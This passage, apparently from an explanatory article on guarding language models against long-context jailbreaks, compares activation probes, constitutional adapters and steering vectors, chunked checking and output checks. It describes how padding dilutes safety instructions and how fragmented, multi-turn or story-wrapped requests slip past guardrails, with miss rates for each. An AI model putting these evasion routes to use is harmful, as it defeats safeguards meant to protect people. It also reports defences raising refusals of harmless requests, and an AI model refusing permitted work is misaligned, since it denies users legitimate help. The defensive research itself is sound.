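Averaging the token scores missed nearly every long attack, while taking the maximum caught nearly all of them but flagged far more harmless prompts. With the maximum, as with chunked detection, a longer prompt has more chances to raise a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the rest, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 59% of the time. Probes with 20 heads (separate sets of learned weights) have more chances to find a high-scoring token, but they varied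 a lot between training runs.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes a weighted average of the scores in every window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. One stray token is less likely to trigger it, and padding outside the window doesn't dilute the average. This resembles chunked detection with overlapping pieces, but each token's activation reflects the text before it, so a window's score also depends on earlier text.

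The two probes with learned attention weights have the same design, but the one that was also trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks, while the other missed 87.9%. This supports the idea that short training examples are a large part of the problem. The long examples made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory. The window probe did almost as well on long attacks without that expense.

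Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model as a classifier. The probe can also classify clear cases itself and pass uncertain ones to a language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the pair had a lower overall error than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google has used these findings in the probes it runs on public versions of Gemini.

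### Safety instructions and changes at every token

A defence written in the prompt can itself have less influence as the prompt grows. *Constitutional adapters* compared safety instructions in the system prompt with changes to the model that act at every token. The researchers first had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents (45 million tokens in total) in which an AI follows the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The documents include fictional stories and conversations about difficult choices, but no jailbreaks.

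They used this text to train a low-rank adapter, a small addition to some of a model's weight matrices. They trained another adapter on similar documents about careful everyday work and subtracted it from the first, to remove effects of style and format. If W is one of the model's matrices and ΔW is the difference between the adapters, the model then uses

W + α·ΔW

where α sets the strength of the defence. They also built steering vectors, which add a learned direction to the activations at each token.

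In the padding test on Qwen3.5-4B mentioned earlier, up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses separated the system prompt from a known jailbreak template. Without padding, the undefended model resisted 44.8% of the attacks. A short safety instruction raised resistance by about 21 percentage points, a summary of the constitution by 43, and the subtracted adapters by 54 to 56. Adding the ordinary refusal direction at every token raised it by 34.

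| Padding (tokens) | Attacks resisted by the undefended model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% |
| 8,192 | 52.5% |
| 16,384 | 50.6% |
| 32,768 | 45.9% |
| 65,536 | 35.9% |

The adapters and steering vectors continued to work at every length, unlike the instructions, which eventually left the model worse off than no defence.

Dilution can explain why a defensive instruction at the start of a long text loses its effect. The instruction is short, so its share of attention falls just as a request's does. But dilution alone would only return the model to its undefended level. Something else, which the experiment doesn't identify, must make a distant instruction worse than no instruction. The instruction also always came before the padding. Repeating it after the padding would show whether its distance from the request matters.

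The earlier formula for a head's contribution to the refusal component, A·v + (1 − A)·u, suggests why acting at every token helps. Adding the refusal direction at every token raises both v (the request's average) and u (the padding's) by some amount c. The contribution becomes

A·(v + c) + (1 − A)·(u + c) = A·v + (1 − A)·u + c

The added c doesn't depend on A, so padding can't dilute it. In the earlier 20,000-token example, c = 0.5 would raise the contribution from −0.18 to 0.32. However, a harmless prompt gets the same increase. At the strengths used in the main tests, refusal steering and the subtracted adapters and steering vectors all increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. The learned steering vectors must work somewhat differently, because their directions were almost at right angles to the refusal direction.

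The defences changed scores on knowledge and mathematics only slightly, but the adapters and learned steering vectors made models worse at coding and using software tools. An operator could lower α for most users and raise it only when a conversation looks suspicious.

These results are promising for context dilution, but the test combined padding with a jailbreak template rather than a plain request. It also used a small model in which three quarters of the layers have linear attention, which takes less compute than the softmax attention in the other layers. Padding may affect ordinary transformers differently.

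### Harm that no single piece contains

Checking a text in pieces works only if at least one piece looks harmful by itself. A request divided into fragments can pass every check if the fragments fall in different pieces. Larger pieces would keep more fragments together but would also dilute them with more harmless text. A guardrail could also check a summary of the whole text, but the summary might omit the fragments.

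Context can also change what a passage means. "Now give the same instructions for a larger building" is harmless after a discussion of heating but potentially dangerous after one about explosives, and a guardrail that checks only this sentence can't distinguish the two cases. Splitting can also cause false alarms, for example when a guardrail checks a threat quoted in a court judgment without the surrounding legal discussion.

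Probes have more context but still miss many attacks in which harmful intent emerges gradually. The window probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, compared with 8.6% of short attacks. It also missed 42.5% of prompts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked the request into a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the same prompts, missed 13.5% of the attacks over several turns and 20.7% of the stories. A probe that took the highest score missed only 2.7% of the attacks over several turns and 3.9% of the stories, but flagged 70.5% of the harmless conversations about security.

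### Checking the reply as well

A check on the model's reply can cover some of these gaps. A useful answer usually has to state the harmful information somewhere, no matter how the attacker arranges the prompt. If a request is scattered over 50 pieces, the model may put it together and answer it in one place. The reply is also often much shorter than the prompt, so there are fewer pieces to check and fewer false alarms. If the model ignores the request and writes about the padding, the reply contains nothing to block.

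The guardrail gains this advantage only if it reads the reply without the padding. Guardrails often receive the user's prompt too, and She and colleagues found that harmless documents in the input could change their verdict on the same reply. A service could check the reply once by itself and once with the prompt. The first check avoids dilution, and the second can catch a reply that is harmful only as an answer to that prompt, such as "yes" or a list of quantities.

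Long replies need splitting as well. Chen and colleagues tested this by surrounding replies from two safety datasets with Wikipedia text, making texts of up to about 16,000 words. Splitting raised the six guardrails' average F1 from 51.8 to 78.5 on one set and from 53.6 to 76.0 on the other. The false-alarm rate rose from 26.3% to 31.5% on the first set and fell slightly on the second, from 24.9% to 23.7%. The padding was artificial, so results may differ for replies that a model wrote at that length.

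Output checks slow down replies, because the service has to hold back the reply until the check finishes or check it in parts as the model writes. They also protect agents less well than chatbots, because each of an agent's actions may look harmless on its own, and the agent may have done part of the harm before a check detects the pattern.
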